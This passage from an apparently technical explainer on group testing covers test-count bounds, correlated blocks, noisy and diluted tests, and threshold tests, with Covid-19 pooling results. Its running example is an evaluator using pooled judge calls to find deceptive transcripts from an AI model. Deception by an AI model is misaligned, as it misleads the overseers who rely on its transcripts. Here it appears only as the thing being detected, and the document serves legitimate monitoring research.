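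This theorem describes what happens as the collection grows without limit, so it does not rule out pooling in practice at a steady 0.2% prevalence. COMP's formula for the near-constant design gives p ln n/(ln 2)² tests per item. At 0.2%, this reaches one test per item only when n has more than a hundred digits. At 5% it does so at about 15,000 items, and at 10% at about 120. The theorem therefore matters for common behaviours but has no practical effect on a search for very rare deception. It also applies only to exact identification, and a tester who accepts a few misclassified items can use far fewer tests.

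### When missed positives matter most

An evaluator looking for deception may accept some false alarms to avoid missing any cases. *Optimal Non-Adaptive Group Testing with One-Sided Error Guarantees* (McMorrow and Scarlett, 2025) proves that if the list must contain every positive but may contain a small proportion of negatives, a fixed design needs fewer tests than exact identification only when a is greater than ½. Above that point, COMP succeeds with k log₂(n/k)/ln 2 tests. For 500 positives among 10,000, the formulas give about 3,100 tests instead of 6,500 for exact identification.

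They also studied the opposite goal, a list that contains no false alarms but may leave out a few positives. This needs only k log₂(n/k) tests for every value of a, although their decoding method is too slow to be practical for large collections. Masked items explain the difference. With relatively few tests, only a small number of positives are masked, but the masked negatives outnumber all the positives. Declaring every masked item negative therefore avoids false alarms and misses only a few positives, whereas avoiding missed positives would require declaring every masked item positive, which would fill the list with false alarms.

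In the running example, a is below ½, so accepting false alarms does not lower the theoretical minimum, but it does help an evaluator who uses COMP, which needs more tests than the minimum. With 259 tests instead of 383, COMP returns about 40 transcripts that include all 20 deceptive ones, and a person could read those 40. COMP is guaranteed to include all 20 only if the judge never calls a positive pool negative, because it clears a deceptive transcript if even one of its pools comes back negative.

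## How many tests are saved when failures come in known blocks?

The evaluator in the running example knows which of the 500 scenarios each transcript came from, but none of the designs so far uses that information. A design that uses it can need far fewer tests if the deceptive transcripts are concentrated in a few scenarios. With a perfect judge, the minimum number of tests needed to identify the 20 deceptive transcripts stays at 205 if they are scattered over 20 scenarios. It falls to 52 if they make up half of each of two scenarios, and to 9 if they make up one whole scenario and the evaluator knows that either all of a scenario's transcripts are deceptive or none are. Knowing the blocks can't reduce the number of tests needed for detection, which is one in every case.

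### Entropy sets the minimum

The counting bound assumes that every set of positives is equally likely. When some patterns are likelier than others, the minimum depends on the entropy of the pattern,

H = Σ P(x) log₂(1/P(x)),

where the sum runs over every possible pattern x of positives and negatives. No design that always identifies every positive can use fewer than H tests on average. Ahn and colleagues explain this through data compression. The test results, written as a string of zeros and ones, must be enough to reconstruct the pattern, so they amount to a code for it, and no lossless code is shorter on average than the entropy. If N patterns are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N, which is the counting bound again.

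Correlation lowers the entropy because the status of one item helps predict the status of another. Suppose two transcripts are each deceptive with probability 10%. The entropy of the pair is 0.94 bits if they are independent, but only 0.47 bits if they always have the same status, because knowing the status of one then reveals the other.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in the running example. If each of the 10,000 transcripts independently has a 0.2% chance of being deceptive, the entropy is about 208 bits. If instead each scenario has a 0.2% chance of producing deception in all 20 runs and otherwise produces none, the prevalence is still 0.2%, but there are only 500 unknowns and the entropy is about 10 bits.

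### The block model

Nikolopoulos, Srinivasavaradhan and colleagues (2020), in *Group testing for connected communities*, worked out the minimum for a population divided into families, and their model fits any collection divided into blocks. There are F blocks of M items each. A block is affected if it contains at least one positive. Exactly k_f blocks are affected, each affected block contains k_m positives, and every arrangement that meets this description is equally likely. There are C(F,k_f) ways to choose the affected blocks and C(M,k_m) ways to choose the positives inside each one, so

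T ≥ log₂ C(F,k_f) + k_f log₂ C(M,k_m).

The first term is the cost of finding the affected blocks, and the second is the cost of sorting their members. With 500 blocks of 20, the three arrangements give:

- *Scattered* (20 blocks with one positive each): 117.7 + 86.4 = 204.1, so at least 205 tests. The bound without blocks was 204.65, so knowing that no scenario contains two positives is worth only half a bit.
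- *Two half-blocks*: 16.9 + 35.0 = 51.9, so at least 52 tests.
- *One whole block*: 9.0 + 0 = 9.0, so at least 9 tests. The second term vanishes because there is only one way to choose 20 positives from 20 items.

In a second version of the model, each block is affected with probability q, and each member of an affected block is positive with probability p. If q is 0.4% and p is one half, two scenarios are affected on average, and on average half the runs in each are deceptive. The bound is then about 59 tests rather than 52, mostly because the tester no longer knows that exactly ten runs in each affected scenario are deceptive.

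### Searching blocks first, then their members

In the method that Nikolopoulos and colleagues propose, the tester first treats each block as a single item and searches for the affected blocks with an ordinary adaptive method. The tester then tests the items inside the affected blocks, either one at a time or in pools, depending on how dense the positives are there. Single tests are best above a density of about 38%.

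When failures fill half of each of two blocks, Hwang's method finds the two affected scenarios among 500 in at most 18 tests. Testing each of their 40 transcripts individually brings the total to at most 58, close to the minimum of 52. When failures fill one whole block, finding the scenario takes 9 tests and testing its 20 transcripts individually takes 20 more, for a total of 29. An evaluator who already knows that every transcript in an affected scenario fails needs only the first 9 tests.

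The next table shows the largest number of tests each approach can need when the same 20 positives are spread over different numbers of scenarios. All pooling uses Hwang's method. The fourth column assumes the tester knows how many positives each affected block contains.

| Positives in each affected block | Lower bound | Blocks first, then single tests | Blocks first, then pools | Ignoring blocks |
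|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 205 | 537 | 237 | 225 |
| 2 of 20 | 144 | 277 | 167 | 225 |
| 4 of 20 | 100 | 142 | 122 | 225 |
| 10 of 20 | 52 | 58 | 72 | 225 |
| 20 of 20 | 9 | 29 | 9 | 225 |

When each affected scenario has only one deceptive run, searching by scenario takes slightly more tests than ignoring the scenarios, and following up with single tests more than doubles the total. When each has ten deceptive runs, searching by scenario removes about three quarters of the tests.

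The tester therefore needs some idea of the density before choosing how to follow up. Nikolopoulos and colleagues estimate it by pooling R representatives from each block. If that pool is positive, they treat the block as dense and test every member individually. They put the members of all other blocks into one ordinary pooled search. With R = M, every affected block gets individual tests, while R = 0 is the same as ignoring the blocks. In their example of 50 blocks of 60 people, R = 0 was best when fewer than about 15% of an affected block's members were infected, and R = M was best above that. In the table, individual tests inside the blocks likewise become the better choice somewhere between 2 and 4 positives in 20.

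### Why the saving is usually logarithmic

If the tester doesn't know the blocks, Hwang's method can need 225 tests to find the 20 positives in the running example, or about 11 per positive. In large collections, the number per positive grows like log₂(n/k). A tester who knows the blocks can locate a whole group of positives at once, but must still confirm each one. If any pattern is possible inside an affected block, every positive needs a pool in which it is the only positive, because any other positive in the pool would mask it. Two positives cannot share such a pool, so identification takes at least one test per positive.

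Knowing the blocks can therefore reduce the number of tests by a factor of at most about 11 in the running example. In large collections, this maximum factor grows like log₂(n/k). Nikolopoulos and colleagues derive the same logarithmic limit for their algorithm. The whole-block arrangement reduces the number of tests from 225 to 29, a factor of about eight.

The evaluator can save more tests only by inferring that some items are positive without confirming each one. When blocks fail whole, the lower bound falls by a factor of about k_m, the number of positives per block, and the evaluator can reach the 9 tests. A judge that reads transcripts also has less to read. If all 20 runs of a scenario behave alike, one run can stand for the rest, so the first pool in a binary search needs 250 transcripts instead of 5,000.

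Pooling saves far fewer tests when almost every run in an affected scenario is deceptive than when every run is. Suppose that exactly one of the 20 runs in each affected scenario is honest. The entropy of which run it is comes to 4.3 bits, but any pool of two or more runs from that scenario contains a deceptive one and tests positive. The tester therefore has to test the runs one at a time, which takes about ten tests on average. Nikpey, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2025), in *Group Testing with General Correlation Using Hypergraphs*, extend this to a whole collection in which all but one of n items are positive. The entropy is only log₂ n, but the number of tests needed grows in proportion to n. Entropy sets a minimum number of tests for every design, but when most items are positive, there may be no design that comes near it.

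### Simulated savings

Nikolopoulos and colleagues simulated two populations of 1,000 people, one with 200 families of five and the other with 20 classes of 50. On average, either about 32 or about 100 people were infected. They averaged the results over 500 random draws and compared their method with binary splitting, which ignores the blocks. Neither method needed the number of infections as an input in these runs.

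For the classes of 50, the density in affected classes ranged from 40% to 80%. Throughout this range, the method needed far fewer tests than binary splitting. It also needed fewer than the counting bound, so no method that ignores the blocks could have matched it. At densities of 50% or more, with the whole class as the first pool, it came close to the lower bound for blocks. With 100 infections instead of 32, it needed 50 to 70 more tests than that bound.

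A third simulation used blocks of 5 to 50 members, with densities between 40% and 80% and a 3% chance that each block was affected. Binary splitting needed 5.2 times as many tests as the lower bound on average. The block method needed 1.1 times the bound when it pooled whole blocks first and 2.4 times when it pooled only one representative from each, since one representative often misses an affected block.

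The method saved up to 55–75% of tests across the experiments. These figures come mostly from blocks where about half or more of the members were infected. The method helped only when density was above about 15%, and the benefit grew with density. The simulated infections also followed the model the method was designed for, so the percentages are what it can save when the block map is correct.

### Using blocks in one or two rounds

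The block search also works with fixed pools. For the two half-blocks, an evaluator could put each scenario into about 14 of 40 random pools and clear every scenario that appears in a negative pool. This leaves the two affected scenarios and, about one time in twenty, an unaffected one. A second round tests the remaining transcripts individually, for a total of about 80 tests, compared with about 290 for the two-round design that ignored scenarios. However, each of the 40 pools would hold about 3,500 transcripts, so the saving depends heavily on the assumption that the judge can handle pools of any size.

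To finish in one round, Nikolopoulos and colleagues add a second set of pools in which no two members of a block share a pool. In the running example, the evaluator could divide the 500 scenarios into five groups of 100. Within each group, one pool takes the first run of every scenario, another takes the second run, and so on, for 20 pools per group and 100 in all. Once the first 40 pools have cleared the unaffected scenarios, most pools in the second set work like individual tests on the remaining transcripts.

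This design uses 140 tests and classifies every run correctly about four times in five. It errs when both affected scenarios fall into the same group, which happens with probability 99/499, or about 20%. Deceptive runs of one scenario then make honest runs of the other look deceptive, producing about ten false alarms but no missed positives. COMP without blocks needed 383 tests and classified every run correctly about a third of the time.

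The evaluator can also leave the pools random and use the blocks only when interpreting the results. Loopy belief propagation does this by repeatedly updating the estimated probabilities that each item is positive and that each block is affected, using each set of estimates to improve the other. It needs estimates of q and p. For 200 families of five at a density of 60%, it made fewer errors than the special pools when there were more than about 240 tests, and more errors when there were fewer. In another simulation, where 15% of the pools that should have been positive came back negative, using family membership in decoding reduced the rate of missed infections by up to 80%.

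### When failures spread from a few starting points

In the model so far, a block is either affected or not, and its members are then positive independently of one another. In the stochastic block infection model of Ahn and colleagues, each person first becomes a "seed" independently with a small probability. Each seed then infects every other member of its own community with probability q₁ and everyone outside it with a lower probability q₂. A large community is therefore more likely to be affected than a small one, and a community with several seeds has more infections.

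Their algorithm uses binary splitting twice, first to find the affected communities and then to find the infected people inside each. The tester needs to know who belongs to which community, but not who met whom. They suggest estimating a network from data such as contact tracing and dividing it into clusters if the communities are unknown.

When there is little spread between communities, the number of tests falls by a factor that grows like

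min{M q₁, log F / log M}.

Here M q₁ is roughly the number of people a seed infects in its own community. If it is one or less, infections barely cluster and there is no gain of this kind. The other term arises because ordinary binary splitting has to find the community and then the person for every infection, while the community method finds each affected community only once. When infections spread more between communities, q₁/(F q₂) replaces M q₁ and the gain shrinks.

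For 500 blocks of 20, log F / log M is about 2. The formula describes growth in very large populations, but it fits the two half-blocks well. Splitting by scenario and then inside each scenario takes at most 143 tests, compared with 301 for ordinary binary splitting. Testing items one at a time inside the two scenarios would reduce the total to 61, because binary splitting works poorly when half the items are positive.

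Ahn and colleagues simulated 1,000 people in 20 communities of 50, with 500 trials for each seed probability. In one setting with many infections, binary splitting averaged 1,044 tests, more than the 1,000 needed to test everyone individually. The community method averaged 708, 32% fewer than binary splitting. Its advantage was greatest for communities of intermediate size, because finding a whole community at once saves little when the community is very small, and most of the searching remains to be done inside it when it is very large.

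### Dorfman pools filled with related items

Even Dorfman's simple scheme needs fewer tests when related items share a pool. Positive correlation makes it more likely that every item in a pool is negative, so fewer pools need retesting. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Positively correlated samples save pooled testing costs*. They also gave a method that builds pools from a graph of frequent social contacts, and in their simulations it used about 20–35% fewer tests than random pooling.

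If the evaluator in the running example makes one pool from each scenario, testing takes 500 tests plus 20 for each affected scenario. The total is 900 if the deceptive transcripts are scattered, 540 if they fill two half-blocks and 520 if they fill one whole block. Random pools of 22 needed up to 895 tests in all three cases. Pooling by scenario therefore adds almost no tests if the failures are scattered and saves about 40% if they are concentrated.

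Larger pools save more tests when failures are confined to a few scenarios, but can require more when failures are scattered. If only k_f scenarios are affected, the best pool size requires about 2√(n k_f) tests instead of 2√(nk). For two affected scenarios, the evaluator would put four scenarios into each pool of 80 and need at most 285 tests. If the 20 deceptive transcripts are scattered, the same pools could require 125 + 20 × 80 = 1,725 tests.

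### Overlapping blocks

Items often belong to more than one group. Students attend several classes, and a transcript might belong both to a scenario and to the set of all runs in which the model could send email. *Group testing for overlapping communities* (Nikolopoulos, Srinivasavaradhan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that each affected community can infect a member independently. A person in two affected communities, each with an infection rate of 50%, is then infected with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%.

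Their adaptive method starts with people who belong to only one community. It pools them by community and tests the members of positive pools individually, which shows how dense the infections are. If the density is above a chosen threshold, the method also individually tests people who belong to more than one community, since their risk is at least as high. Everyone else goes into an ordinary pooled search.

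The method was tested on 100 random populations of 3,000 people in about 200 communities, with about 5% of people infected. On average, it needed over 55% fewer tests than either its predecessor for separate blocks or binary splitting. With fixed random pools, a decoder that knew the communities made no errors with 1,200 or more tests. COMP needed 1,800 tests to do the same, and a version of the decoder that didn't know the communities needed 2,100. Across all the experiments, the saving was 30–65%.

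The method requires the correct overlaps between communities, but not exact infection rates. When the testers treated overlapping communities as separate, it performed worse, and in some cases ordinary pooled testing would have needed fewer tests.

### Any correlation at all

Nikpey and colleagues replace the blocks with a list of every possible set of positives, with a probability for each set. They represent the list as a hypergraph, a network whose links can each join any number of items, with one link for each possible set. Separate blocks, overlapping communities and spreading infections are all special cases of this model.

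At each step, the algorithm looks for a pool whose result, positive or negative, will rule out a substantial share of the probability. It then removes the sets that contradict the result and rescales the remaining probabilities. If no such pool is left, each remaining item is either very likely or very unlikely to be positive, so the algorithm tests all the unlikely ones together and, if they are negative, tests the likely ones individually.

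The average number of tests is at most a constant times H + μ, where μ is the expected number of positives, if μ is a reliable guide to the actual number. The bound includes μ because, as with the single honest run, confirming positives can take more tests than the entropy implies. This guarantee covers far more situations than the block results but is looser. For the two half-blocks, it gives about 150 tests, compared with 58 for searching the blocks.

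The greater obstacle is that the tester must give the algorithm a probability for every pattern of failures that could occur, and ten thousand transcripts have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns. An evaluator could get these probabilities only from a simpler model, such as one with blocks, and would then depend on that model being right.

### When only a contact graph is known

*Graph-Aware Group Testing with Locally Clustered Infections* (Li, Chai and Zhang, September 2026) describes a design that needs much less information. The tester knows which people are in contact, but not the communities, infection rates or strengths of contact. The model assumes that infection starts with a few people and spreads along the links between contacts, so there are at most as many connected clusters of infected people as there were initial infections.

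Restricting positives to a few clusters greatly reduces the number of possible patterns. For 20 positives in at most two clusters among 10,000 items, where no item has more than five links, their formula allows at most about 2⁹⁹ patterns, compared with 2²⁰⁵ for an arbitrary set of 20. The information-theoretic minimum number of tests therefore falls by at least half.

Each pool is built around one representative item, and the representatives are spread as far apart on the graph as possible. Other items are assigned to pools at random, with a higher probability for pools whose representatives are closer. The expected pool size and the expected number of pools per item stay fixed. Each infected cluster then makes fewer pools positive, so more pools are left to clear the negatives. Among the patterns that agree with the results, the decoder favors those with few positives and few links between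 a positive and a negative.

They prove that, under certain conditions on distances in the graph, each negative item is more likely to be cleared than with an ordinary Bernoulli design. Their guarantee of exact recovery is less impressive, because it applies to ordinary Bernoulli pools with the new decoder, and the number of tests grows like K log(n/K) for K infections among n people, the same rate as when infections are scattered. The evidence that the whole design saves tests comes from simulations, in which it identified infections more accurately than existing methods. The simulations used four kinds of artificial network with 1,000 people each and two recorded contact networks with about 3,000 each.

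### What a wrong block map costs

With a perfect judge, wrong blocks add tests to the adaptive block searches but don't cause errors, because these searches classify an item only after testing it or clearing it in a negative pool. Fixed pools decoded with COMP still cannot miss a positive, but wrong blocks can cause more false alarms.

Replacing tests with a wrong assumption can produce wrong answers. Suppose the evaluator assumes that all runs of a scenario fail together, but in fact only half the runs in each of two scenarios are deceptive. The search finds the two scenarios and labels all 40 of their runs deceptive, although half are honest. If the evaluator also tests only one run per scenario, there is an even chance of missing each affected scenario and a one-in-four chance of finding no deception at all. If the 20 deceptive runs are instead scattered across scenarios, that chance rises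 to 36%. Testing one pool of all the transcripts would have shown whether any deception was present.

Decoders that favour expected patterns carry a similar risk. Belief propagation can discount a lone positive in a block that otherwise looks clean, and the graph decoder of Li and colleagues penalises an explanation for every link between a positive and a negative. If failures do not follow the blocks or the graph, these preferences can make the decoder choose the wrong explanation.

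An adaptive evaluator can guard against a wrong map with a modest number of extra tests. It finds the affected scenarios by binary splitting, then tests every run of the first one individually. This shows how dense the failures are, at least if the affected scenarios resemble one another, so the evaluator can choose between individual tests and splitting for the rest. This method takes at most 31 tests for the whole block and 61 for the two half-blocks. For the scattered arrangement it takes 335, about 11% more than the 301 that binary splitting needs without a map.

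## What happens when a pooled test makes mistakes?

The counts so far assume that a pool tests positive exactly when it contains a positive item. Real tests make several kinds of mistakes, and the kind matters as much as the frequency. If 10% of results flip at random, the minimum number of tests nearly doubles. If the test misses the same items every time, repeating it will not find them. If a positive item is harder to detect among many negative ones, it can be worth putting related items in the same pool even when this takes more tests.

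### Results that flip at random

In the simplest error model, each result is wrong with the same probability ρ, independently of the others. A pool of only honest transcripts therefore tests positive with probability ρ, and any other pool tests negative with probability ρ, whether it has one deceptive transcript or twenty.

A single wrong result can make an adaptive search reach the wrong conclusion. In the earlier example of binary splitting, transcripts 6 and 11 out of 16 were deceptive. If the test of 1–8 wrongly comes back negative, the evaluator sets all eight aside and never finds transcript 6. If the test of 1–4 wrongly comes back positive, the evaluator then gets negative results for 1–2 and for 3, and concludes that 4 is deceptive without testing it alone.

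With a perfect test, the average number of tests cannot be lower than the entropy H of the pattern of positives. Ahn and colleagues proved that with random flips it cannot be lower than about

H / (1 − h(ρ)),

where h is the same function that measured the information in a test earlier. A result that would have carried one bit now carries only 1 − h(ρ). At an error rate of 10%, h(ρ) is 0.469, so 0.531 bits remain and the minimum rises by a factor of 1/0.531, or about 1.9. The 205 tests for 20 scattered positives become about 386, and the 52 for two half-blocks become about 98. An error rate of 1% adds only 9%, but a rate of 25% multiplies the minimum by more than five. At 50% the result is a coin toss and no number of tests is enough.

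The bound holds for any adaptive design and any correlation between items. Strictly, it applies to large collections and a probability of error that approaches zero, but the proof also gives a minimum error rate for evaluators who run fewer tests. An evaluator who ran only 205 tests on the scattered arrangement, with 10% of results flipping, would name the wrong set at least 46% of the time.

An evaluator can reduce errors by repeating each test and taking the majority result. Three repeats reduce a 10% error rate to 2.8%, and eleven reduce it to 0.03%. Binary splitting can take 301 tests in the running example, so the evaluator would need about eleven repeats of each, or about 3,300 tests, to have a 90% chance that every majority is right. Searches designed for noisy results need far fewer tests. The search used by Ahn and colleagues takes the number of tests needed without noise, divided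 by 1 − h(ρ), plus a smaller number that depends on the acceptable chance of error.

They applied it both to ordinary binary splitting and to the method that searches communities first. The number of tests rises by the same factor for both methods, so unless the tester demands an extremely small chance of error, knowing the blocks saves about the same proportion of tests as before. For the two half-blocks, 301 and 143 tests become roughly 570 and 270, not counting the extra tests.

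### Missed positives

Some tests rarely raise a false alarm but often miss positives. The Z-channel model describes the extreme case, in which there are no false alarms and a pool with positives tests negative with probability ϑ, however many it contains.

These errors are especially harmful to COMP, the decoding method that clears every item in a negative pool. With the 383 fixed pools described earlier, each transcript was in about 13 of them. If the judge misses 10% of the positive pools, the chance that all 13 of a deceptive transcript's pools test positive is 0.9¹³, or about 25%, so COMP would find about five of the 20 deceptive transcripts.

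A more tolerant decoder clears a transcript only if several of its pools are negative. Suppose the evaluator runs 750 tests, puts each transcript in 26 pools and clears those with at least eight negative results. By a rough calculation, about 35 honest transcripts would remain on the list, and about one search in 16 would wrongly clear a deceptive transcript.

Missed positives do less damage than flips at the same rate, because a positive result is still conclusive. Inconclusive results do even less, because the evaluator knows which tests to rerun. The table gives the minimum number of tests for 20 scattered positives when each kind of problem occurs at a 10% rate.

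| Problem | Most information per test | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 bit | 205 |
| 10% of results are inconclusive | 0.90 bits | about 228 |
| 10% of positive pools test negative | 0.76 bits | about 269 |
| 10% of results flip | 0.53 bits | about 386 |

If a judge guessed in the 10% of tests where it would otherwise return "unsure", it would be wrong in about 5% of all tests, and the minimum number of tests would rise from 228 to about 287. Evaluators should therefore let the judge return "unsure".

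### Dilution

In both of these models, the error rate does not depend on what else is in the pool. With dilution it does, because each negative item added to a pool makes a positive one harder to detect.

PCR tests for Covid-19 show how dilution can make a pooled test miss an infection. The machine roughly doubles the viral material in each cycle and counts the cycles until it can detect the virus. Mixing one infected sample with n − 1 clean ones reduces the concentration by a factor of n, so detection takes log₂ n more cycles. With a limit of 40 cycles, a pool of eight therefore reveals a single infection only if the infected sample, tested alone, would need at most 37 cycles. Comess, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Modeling for Practical Pooled Testing During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, checked this against positive samples from a Stanford hospital. For pools of up to 30, fewer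 than 15% of the samples were too weak to detect, so dilution did only moderate harm there.

Several positives in one pool partly offset the dilution. In a simple model, the test misses each positive independently with probability ϑ, so a pool with ℓ positives tests negative with probability ϑ^ℓ. If ϑ is one half, a pool with ten positives tests negative only about one time in a thousand.

Dilution is worst in the largest pools, which also save the most tests. Binary splitting begins with the whole collection, so if the judge misses 20 deceptive transcripts among 10,000, the search ends after one test with a finding of no deception. If the judge is reliable only for pools of up to 50 transcripts, checking the whole collection for any deception takes 200 tests instead of one. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Group Testing Enables Asymptomatic Screening for COVID-19 Mitigation*, allowed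 for dilution when they designed a screening programme for 100,000 people, and their best pool sizes were between 10 and 35.

### Errors that recur

Repeating a test helps only if its errors are independent. Suppose that 8% of deceptive transcripts contain lies that a particular judge can never detect, and that each test misses 2% of the rest by chance. Testing each transcript once misses about 10% of the deceptive ones. Testing each one three times, or even a hundred times, and counting any positive result still misses about 8%.

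Covid-19 tests have recurring errors of this kind. A laboratory divides each person's sample into portions for the pooled and individual tests, and every portion has nearly the same viral load. A sample with very little virus therefore tends to test negative every time. Lin and colleagues compared this pattern with a model in which errors were independent. They studied Dorfman's scheme and the square array, in which the laboratory arranges the samples in a grid, pools each row and each column, and retests every sample whose row and column are both positive.

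They proved that recurring errors lead to fewer missed infections than independent errors, with no change in false positives. This is because both schemes declare a person infected only if every test of that person's sample is positive, which means two tests in Dorfman's scheme and three in the array. If each test independently caught 90% of infections, all three array tests would be positive for only 73% of infected people. If the same 10% of samples failed every time, the array would still catch 90%. COMP benefits in the same way. If the judge always missed the same transcripts and never missed the others, COMP would find about 18 of the 20 deceptive transcripts in the previous example instead of five.

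The effect reverses when one positive result is enough for a positive verdict. Three independent tests that each miss 10% of positives would together miss 0.1%, but three tests that all miss the same positives would still miss 10%. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often a judge errs and whether it repeats the same errors before deciding how to combine its results.

False positives in the laboratory mostly come from contamination. If it happens after the laboratory has divided a person's sample, it is unlikely to affect more than one part. Lin and colleagues therefore suggest confirming each case with an extra individual test. This removes most of the false positives and loses few real ones, because a sample with enough virus to show up in a pool will nearly always test positive alone. The extra test doesn't help if the original sample was contaminated, so they also suggest collecting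 two separate samples from each person.

### Pooling related items under dilution

The earlier proofs that pooling related people saves tests assumed either a perfect test or one with a fixed sensitivity. Wan, Zhang and Frazier (2021), in *Correlation Improves Group Testing*, accounted for dilution and found that pools of related people catch a larger share of infections but may need more tests than random pools of the same size.

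In the model, a sample with viral load v tests positive with probability p(v), which rises with v and is zero if there is no virus. A pool's viral load is the average of its n members' loads. The laboratory uses Dorfman's scheme, and prevalence is the same for random and related pools.

The theorem applies when prevalence is very low. A random pool that contains an infection then almost always contains just one, so its average viral load is that person's load divided by the pool size, n. In a related pool, a close contact may be infected too, which raises the average, and the chance of this doesn't vanish as prevalence falls. Since the probability of a positive test, p, never decreases as viral load rises, the related pool is at least as likely to test positive. Related pools therefore miss no more infections than random ones, and strictly fewer if p always increases with viral load.

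The extra tests come from the same improvement. A pool that correctly tests positive requires n more tests, while a pool whose only infection is missed gets no follow-up. Wan and colleagues show this with pools of two. A pair always tests positive if both members are infected, and with probability q if only one is. In the related pairs, either both people are infected or neither is.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, 1% of people are infected and q is 20%. With related pairs, ten pools contain an infection and all ten test positive, so the laboratory runs 1,020 tests and finds all 20 infected people. With random pairs, nearly 20 pools contain an infection but only about four test positive, so the laboratory runs about 1,008 tests and finds about four of the infected people. Random pairs take fewer tests whenever q is below one half, but only because they miss so many infections.

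For this reason, Wan and colleagues argue against judging a scheme by the number of people screened per test, since a test that never came back positive would score best. They instead use the number of infections found per test, which is nearly five times higher for the related pairs in the example. They also prove more generally that, again at very low prevalence, related pools do at least as well on this measure if a test is positive exactly when the viral load exceeds a fixed limit. With a more gradual p, related pools could do slightly worse, because a pool may test positive even when none of its members would alone. For a realistic PCR test, the possible loss is close to zero.

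With the pairs, the extra tests arise only if two infections together are more than twice as likely as one to produce a positive result. This cannot happen if a judge overlooks each deceptive transcript independently. Suppose such a judge is perfect on single transcripts but overlooks each deceptive one half the time in a pool of 20. An evaluator who pools the two half-blocks by scenario almost certainly gets two positive pools and finds all 20 deceptive transcripts with 540 tests. With random pools of 20, the evaluator needs about 700 tests and finds about ten. If the deceptive transcripts are scattered over 20 scenarios, pooling by scenario has no such advantage, because each affected pool contains only one deceptive transcript.

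### Evidence from the pandemic

Wan and colleagues simulated an epidemic among 10,000 people over 100 days, using realistic household sizes and screening everyone every five days in pools of 20. Random pools resulted in about 4,400 infections, compared with 3,800 when pools grouped people by wider community and 3,400 when people from the same household shared a pool. Both kinds of non-random pool also used fewer tests, partly because there were fewer infections to follow up.

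A supply of 40,000 tests was too small for any random-pooling plan in the simulation. Community pools of ten allowed screening every five days, and about 3,200 people were infected. Household pools of ten allowed screening every four days, and about 2,500 were infected, or 22% fewer. Part of this benefit applies only to epidemics, where people with undetected infections infect others. A missed deceptive transcript does not make other transcripts deceptive, so the gain in sensitivity is more relevant to an evaluator than the fall in infections.

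Field data suggest the same. Barak and colleagues pooled more than 130,000 samples in Israel and missed fewer infections than they would have expected if infected people had been spread randomly among the pools. They described a "hitchhiker effect", in which a weak positive is detected because a strong one shares its pool. In a model of this effect by Comess and colleagues, one infected person infects each other member of the pool with probability τ. When prevalence is low, a pool of n people with at least one infection then contains about 1 + (n − 1)τ infected people. With ten people and a τ of 17%, a typical household rate for Covid-19, about 2.5 people in the pool are infected. The pool's result then depends mainly on the strongest sample in it.

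In Wan and colleagues' simulations of spouses, sensitivity was 31% higher than under independence when prevalence was low and 19% higher when it was high. However, they point out that infections within the pool also raise prevalence in this model, so these gains reflect both correlation and more infections.

### Threshold tests

A threshold test is positive only if the pool contains at least t positives. Ordinary pooling is the case t = 1. A test with t = 2 is an extreme form of dilution, since it always misses a lone positive but always detects two or more. If the evaluator pools by scenario, such a test finds both half-blocks but none of the scattered positives, and a test of a single transcript is always negative.

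A tester can get around this in two simple ways. A tester who already has t − 1 known positives can add them to every pool, so that one more positive reaches the threshold. If the test counts copies, the tester can instead put each item into the pool t times. Either method turns a threshold test into an ordinary one, so a threshold need not make identification harder.

Surprisingly, a threshold can reduce the number of tests needed to identify positives. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Threshold Group Testing*, van der Hofstad, Müller and Riddlesden (2026) studied fixed designs that put every item into the same number of randomly chosen pools. Threshold testing takes as many tests as ordinary pooling when positives are rare, but fewer when they are more common, though still a shrinking share of a growing collection.

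Masking, which limits ordinary fixed designs, explains this. An item affects a pool's result only if the pool contains exactly t − 1 other positives. For t = 1, there must be no others, so pools have to be small enough to hold about 0.7 positives on average. For t = 2, the pools that best avoid masking hold about 1.8, so each item can be in more than two and a half times as many pools. The share of those pools in which the item affects the result falls from 50% to 29%, but the item still affects more results overall.

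There is no saving in tests with 20 positives among 10,000. With 100 positives, the formula gives a rough estimate of 724 tests for t = 2, compared with 959 for ordinary fixed pools and 664 for the best adaptive design.

van der Hofstad and colleagues proved that these numbers are both necessary and sufficient for t = 2 in this type of design. For larger thresholds, their proof of sufficiency relied on a conjecture. Coja-Oghlan, van der Hofstad and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms for Threshold Group Testing*, then gave a reasonably fast method that reaches the same numbers for every fixed t, using compartments arranged in a ring. Nobody has yet shown that no other fixed design could do better.

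The advantage seems to disappear when a constant share of items is positive. For a broad class of designs with pools of limited size, van der Hofstad and colleagues proved that the number of threshold tests must grow at least as fast as n log n, whereas testing n items individually takes n ordinary tests. Adding known positives or extra copies avoids this problem.

*Group Testing with Selectable Thresholds* describes a design in which the tester can choose a different threshold for each test. Ordinary tests find nearly all the positives, and tests with higher thresholds find the rest. As the highest available threshold rises, the number of tests approaches the counting bound, even where ordinary fixed pools cannot reach it. No threshold can bring the number below that bound, because each result is still a yes or a no.

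A real test is unlikely to have such a sharp threshold. It might always miss one positive, always detect four and give unpredictable results with two or three. The same paper cites Damaschke's result that, in the worst case, the tester then cannot identify the positives exactly. In this example, the tester can still produce a list with at most two false alarms and at most two missed positives.

### Counting tests

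A counting test reports how many positives are in the pool. One test of all 10,000 transcripts would show whether any are positive and give the exact prevalence. Counting also helps identify the positives, because each result can carry more than one bit of information. With 20 positives, a result has at most 21 possible values, so the counting bound falls from 205 tests to 47, although the bound doesn't provide a design that reaches it.

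Pooled tests can identify positives even when they are common. For example, if an evaluator has four transcripts and doesn't know which are deceptive, three tests that each count the deceptive transcripts in a pool are always enough to identify them. The pools are transcripts 1, 2 and 4; 1, 3 and 4; and 2, 3 and 4. If the counts are 1, 2 and 1, the difference between the first two shows that 3 is deceptive and 2 is honest. The third pool has only one deceptive transcript, so 4 is honest, and 1 must be the other deceptive transcript. Three yes-or-no tests would not always be enough, because they have only eight possible sequences of results and there are 16 possible patterns of honest and deceptive transcripts.

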